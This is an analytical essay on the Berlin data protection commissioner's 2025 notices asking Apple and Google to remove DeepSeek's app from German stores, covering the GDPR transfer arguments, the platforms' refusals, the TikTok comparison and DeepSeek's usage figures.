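### The demands of 6 May

On 6 May 2025 Kamp asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German app stores, stop transferring users' data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek did none of these, although removing the apps was the easiest option and it had already done so in Italy and South Korea.

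Accounts of DeepSeek's response differ. Matussek (2025), in *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal*, reported for Bloomberg that DeepSeek had ignored the request. Kamp's office wrote in its annual report, *Jahresbericht der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum 31. Dezember 2025*, that the company had refused. A refusal seems more likely. Kamp also said that DeepSeek had failed to give her convincing evidence of how China protects German users' data, which suggests that it had sent her something.

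Kamp had better evidence than the Garante that the GDPR applied. Both stores described the app in German, and people could use it in German. DeepSeek had told Keber's office by March that its service was not aimed at the European market, which is hard to reconcile with offering the app in German.

Kamp found a breach of Article 46(1), the GDPR's rule on safeguards for transfers to countries without an adequacy decision. Under the GDPR, a company must be able to show that it complies, so DeepSeek's failure to show how it protected the data was enough for her to find a breach. She did not have to prove that anyone in China had misused the data.

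### Who sent the notices

On 27 June Kamp's office reported the app as illegal content to Apple Distribution International and Google Ireland, which operate the two app stores. It did so "in close coordination" with the commissioners of Baden-Württemberg, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen, according to its press release, *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany* (2025).

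Keber's office therefore supported the step, but neither the press release nor the annual report names the office as a sender of the notices. Berlin made the demand in May, assessed the transfers and sent the notices. Kamp chaired the conference of German data protection authorities in 2025. In March the chair had suggested that Rhineland-Palatinate coordinate any further joint action, and there is no public explanation of why Berlin took the lead instead.

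The backing of other states had some value, because Kamp's powers end at Berlin's borders and she was asking for a block throughout Germany. But she did not need those powers to send a notice, because anyone may report illegal content under the DSA, which sets out how online platforms must deal with it.

Kamp first informed the Federal Network Agency, which enforces the DSA in Germany. The agency could do little about the stores' decisions, since both operators are based in Ireland. The Irish regulator and the European Commission supervise them under the DSA.

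### What a notice obliges a platform to do

The DSA defines illegal content broadly, to include information that breaks EU or national law through its connection with an activity, such as providing a service. Kamp interprets this to mean that an app in a store is illegal content if the service behind it violates the GDPR.

A notice under Article 16 then starts a fixed procedure:

1. The sender explains why the content is illegal, says exactly where it is and declares that the report is accurate to the best of their knowledge.
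2. The platform confirms that it has received the notice and assesses it promptly, carefully and objectively.
3. The platform tells the sender what it has decided and how to contest the decision. If it removes the content, it must also give its reasons to whoever supplied it, in this case DeepSeek.
4. A sender who disagrees can use the platform's internal complaints system under Article 20. This must stay open for at least six months after the decision, and the platform may not leave the complaint to software alone.
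5. The sender can also go to a certified dispute settlement body under Article 21, but that body cannot impose a binding solution.

Liability rules put pressure on a platform to act on a notice, though it never has to agree with the sender. A platform is normally not liable for illegal content it does not know about. A notice can end that protection, but only if a careful company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A notice about a pirated film will often pass this test. Kamp's notice rested on the law of international data transfers and on the powers of the Chinese state, so Apple and Google could refuse it at much less risk.

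### Why Kamp did not impose a fine

Kamp could have fined DeepSeek. She decided against it because she could not have enforced the penalty in China, Matussek reported. The appointment of Prighter in Vienna did not change that.

heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* pointed out that authorities normally punish GDPR violations with fines and that a block by this route would be a novelty. A block would also have worked without any cooperation from DeepSeek.

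Even if Apple and Google had blocked the app, Germans could still have opened the chatbot in a browser, as Italians did after the Garante's ban. Removing an app from a store also does not by itself delete it from phones that already have it.

### Google and Apple refuse

Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back* reported that by August Google had said it did not intend to remove the app, and that Apple, according to Kamp's office, had not responded. The app was still in both stores on 11 August, according to a Euractiv report summarised in Ground News' *Google keeps DeepSeek on German app store, spiting data protectors* (2025).

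Apple later refused as well. Kamp's annual report, which covers the period to the end of 2025, records that both companies declined to block the app but does not give their reasons. Christakis and Raj found DeepSeek still available in both German stores at the end of January 2026.

In the annual report, Kamp's office announced that it would file complaints under Article 20 and explain again why it considered the transfers unlawful. If the complaints failed, it could still start a dispute settlement procedure. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a result or confirmation that the office filed the complaints. If Google's statement in August 2025 reflected its formal decision, the minimum six-month period for contesting it ended in February 2026.

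The notice did not get the app blocked, but the office still called it a "pragmatic" way of tackling serious data protection violations and said it would closely monitor transfers to China.

### Did DeepSeek transfer the data?

Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble and co-author of *DeepSeek One Year Later*, argues that Kamp chose the wrong part of the GDPR. In his analysis for the IAPP, he relies on the EDPB's Guidelines 05/2021, which contain the three transfer conditions that Keber's office had summarised in its annual report.

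In Example 1 of the guidelines, a woman in Italy orders a dress from an online shop, entering her name and address on its website. The shop has no presence in the EU, but the GDPR applies to it because it targets European customers. The EDPB concludes that her disclosure of the data is not a transfer, because she is giving the shop her own data and is not acting as a controller or processor.

The woman in Stuttgart is in the same position when she sends her prompt straight to DeepSeek. If nothing more happened to the prompt, Christakis would be right and Article 46 would not apply.

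But Kamp had also accused DeepSeek of transferring the data to "Chinese data processors", which the guidelines cover in another example. Here the online shop engages a processor outside the EU to handle its orders. The customer still makes no transfer when she gives the shop her details, but the shop makes one when it passes them to the processor, and it must then comply with Chapter V. A Chinese company that is subject to the GDPR when it collects prompts, and that passes them to a Chinese contractor, fits this example even though the data stay in China at that stage.

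The wording of Kamp's annual report is closer to this argument than that of her press release. The report says that DeepSeek could not show adequate protection when it passes data to Chinese processors. Christakis's objection is therefore a good answer to the claim that every upload is a transfer, but it does not refute Kamp's case. He accepts in his analysis that transfers may occur, as DeepSeek did in its privacy terms of February 2025.

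Her case still depends on who the processors are and what they do with the data, and her office has published neither. A company that rents servers to DeepSeek is probably a processor, but if DeepSeek stores the prompts on its own machines, the storage involves no transfer.

The best public evidence is the South Korean regulator's finding that DeepSeek had sent prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology. The finding does not show that DeepSeek did the same with German users' prompts, and DeepSeek said it had stopped doing so almost four weeks before Kamp's demand.

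Kamp's main worry was that Chinese authorities can demand data from Chinese companies. Even if she is right about the processors, the authorities can demand data from DeepSeek as easily as from its contractors. If DeepSeek ended the transfers by moving all the work in-house, the woman's letter would be no safer. Standard contract clauses would not help much either, because both companies would be subject to the same Chinese law.

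Article 32, the security rule the Garante had used, fits this worry better. Kamp would have had to do more work to prove a breach of it, but she would have avoided the argument over the word "transfer", which gave Apple and Google an easy reason to doubt that the breach she reported was obvious.

### Should app stores decide?

Christakis also objects to the procedure. According to *From Transfers to Takedowns*, the Cross-Border Data Forum's summary of his longer article on the case, he considers Apple and Google unsuited to judging complex data protection disputes. He also warns that non-binding notices could make an app "illegal" in one EU country while it remains acceptable in another.

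If Apple had accepted Berlin's notice, DeepSeek would have been removed from its store without any authority having formally banned the service in Germany. DeepSeek would have complained first to Apple, which had neither investigated the data flows nor made the accusation. Apple also has a competing interest because it sells its own AI features, and Google has a rival chatbot.

The argument for the notice is that Kamp had no better option. DeepSeek had refused her demand, she could not collect a fine, and Italy's experience suggested that a ban addressed only to the Chinese companies would not shut down the service. The Cross-Border Data Forum summary concedes that the enforcement gap is real, citing Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company that several European regulators have fined with little effect.

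Christakis proposes that authorities normally keep using their GDPR powers for companies that cooperate or have an office in the EU. Against an uncooperative company with no EU office, they could use an order under Article 9 of the DSA as a last resort. Unlike a notice, such an order is binding, and a court can review it. Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025) already has a separate section for orders from national authorities, although authorities can submit them through the same system as notices.

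It is unclear whether Kamp could have issued an order under Article 9. The article sets out what an order must contain and how a platform must report back, but the authority's power to issue the order must come from another law. The GDPR's enforcement powers are directed mainly at controllers and processors, and Apple and Google are neither for the chats people send to DeepSeek, so she would probably have needed a basis in a law other than the GDPR.

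She could first have formally ordered DeepSeek to stop the processing, then sent the stores that order with her notice. Apple and Google would then have had a regulator's formal decision instead of a legal opinion they had to assess themselves. DeepSeek might have ignored the order, as it largely ignored the Italian one, or challenged it in court. Neither the press release nor the annual report mentions such an order.

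The boundary between the GDPR and the DSA has since become less clear. In Tech Policy Press' *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech*, Daphne Keller argues that a judgment of the EU's highest court makes it easier to avoid the DSA's notice procedure by framing a complaint as a data protection claim. A platform might then lose its protection from liability even for content it did not know was unlawful. But Keller is writing about personal data in posts that a platform hosts. DeepSeek's chats do not pass through the app stores, so the judgment probably does not make Apple or Google responsible for them.

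### TikTok had an office in Dublin

The Irish Data Protection Commission had much more power over TikTok, which has its European headquarters in Ireland. The commission was therefore the lead regulator and had a local company it could act against. On 30 April 2025 it fined TikTok Technology Limited €530 million for unlawfully transferring European users' data to China, and prohibited the transfers. The problem in Example 1 did not arise, because an Irish company exported the data.

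The data transfers continued nonetheless. On 13 November 2025 the Irish High Court provisionally barred the regulator from enforcing its measures until the courts have decided whether the transfers are lawful. In the meantime, TikTok only had to tell all its European users about the case. Kamp's office explained the notification in *TikTok muss Nutzer:innen über Datenübermittlungen nach China informieren* (2025), and Kamp welcomed this requirement. As of early December 2026 there is no public sign of a final judgment.

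The regulator could therefore hold a company with an EU office to account, but this did not stop the transfers quickly. TikTok had a great deal to lose and used the courts to delay the order. DeepSeek could refuse Berlin and leave its app in the stores. The immediate difference for a user in Stuttgart was modest, since it was only that TikTok had to tell her regulators considered its transfers illegal.

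### How many people use DeepSeek?

The app had more than 50 million downloads from Google's store by July 2025, according to PC Gamer's *The transfer of user data by DeepSeek to China is unlawful* (2025). This figure is cumulative and worldwide, so it does not show how many downloads were in Germany or how many people still used the app.

Christakis and Raj cite a finding from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models. It found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, rose by 960% in the nine months after R1 came out. This figure covers the models, not the app. The European actions were mostly aimed at the hosted chatbot, so the increase is very little evidence of whether they worked.

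Microsoft's estimates, published in January 2026, are closer to the point because they concern use in individual countries. Christakis and Raj report these market shares:

| Country | DeepSeek's estimated share |
|---|---|
| China | 89% |
| Belarus | 56% |
| Cuba | 49% |
| Russia | 43% |
| Iran | 25% |
| Syria | 23% |
| Ethiopia | 18% |
| Zimbabwe | 17% |

Microsoft also estimated that DeepSeek's usage in Africa was two to four times higher than in other regions, and found that adoption in Europe and North America had remained low. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and has banned its employees from using it, so it has an interest in the subject.

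Christakis and Raj conclude that regulation at least partly slowed DeepSeek's adoption in the West. This is plausible, since warnings and bans on work devices must have put some people off, but their account also contains other explanations for the pattern. In Belarus, Cuba, Russia, Iran and Syria, sanctions or other restrictions limit access to American services. Some Chinese phones come with DeepSeek installed, and a free chatbot is especially attractive where people cannot afford a subscription. Europeans could easily choose ChatGPT or another American product, and many might have done so even if no regulator had mentioned DeepSeek.

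The timing of the data protection authorities' warnings makes it hard to isolate their effect. Most came within weeks of the app's sudden success, when its popularity might have faded anyway, and security agencies and employers were imposing their own restrictions in the same period.

A comparison between Italy, where DeepSeek withdrew its app, and Germany, where it did not, would be more informative. It would need figures for app and website use in both countries from before and after January 2025, which the published estimates do not provide.
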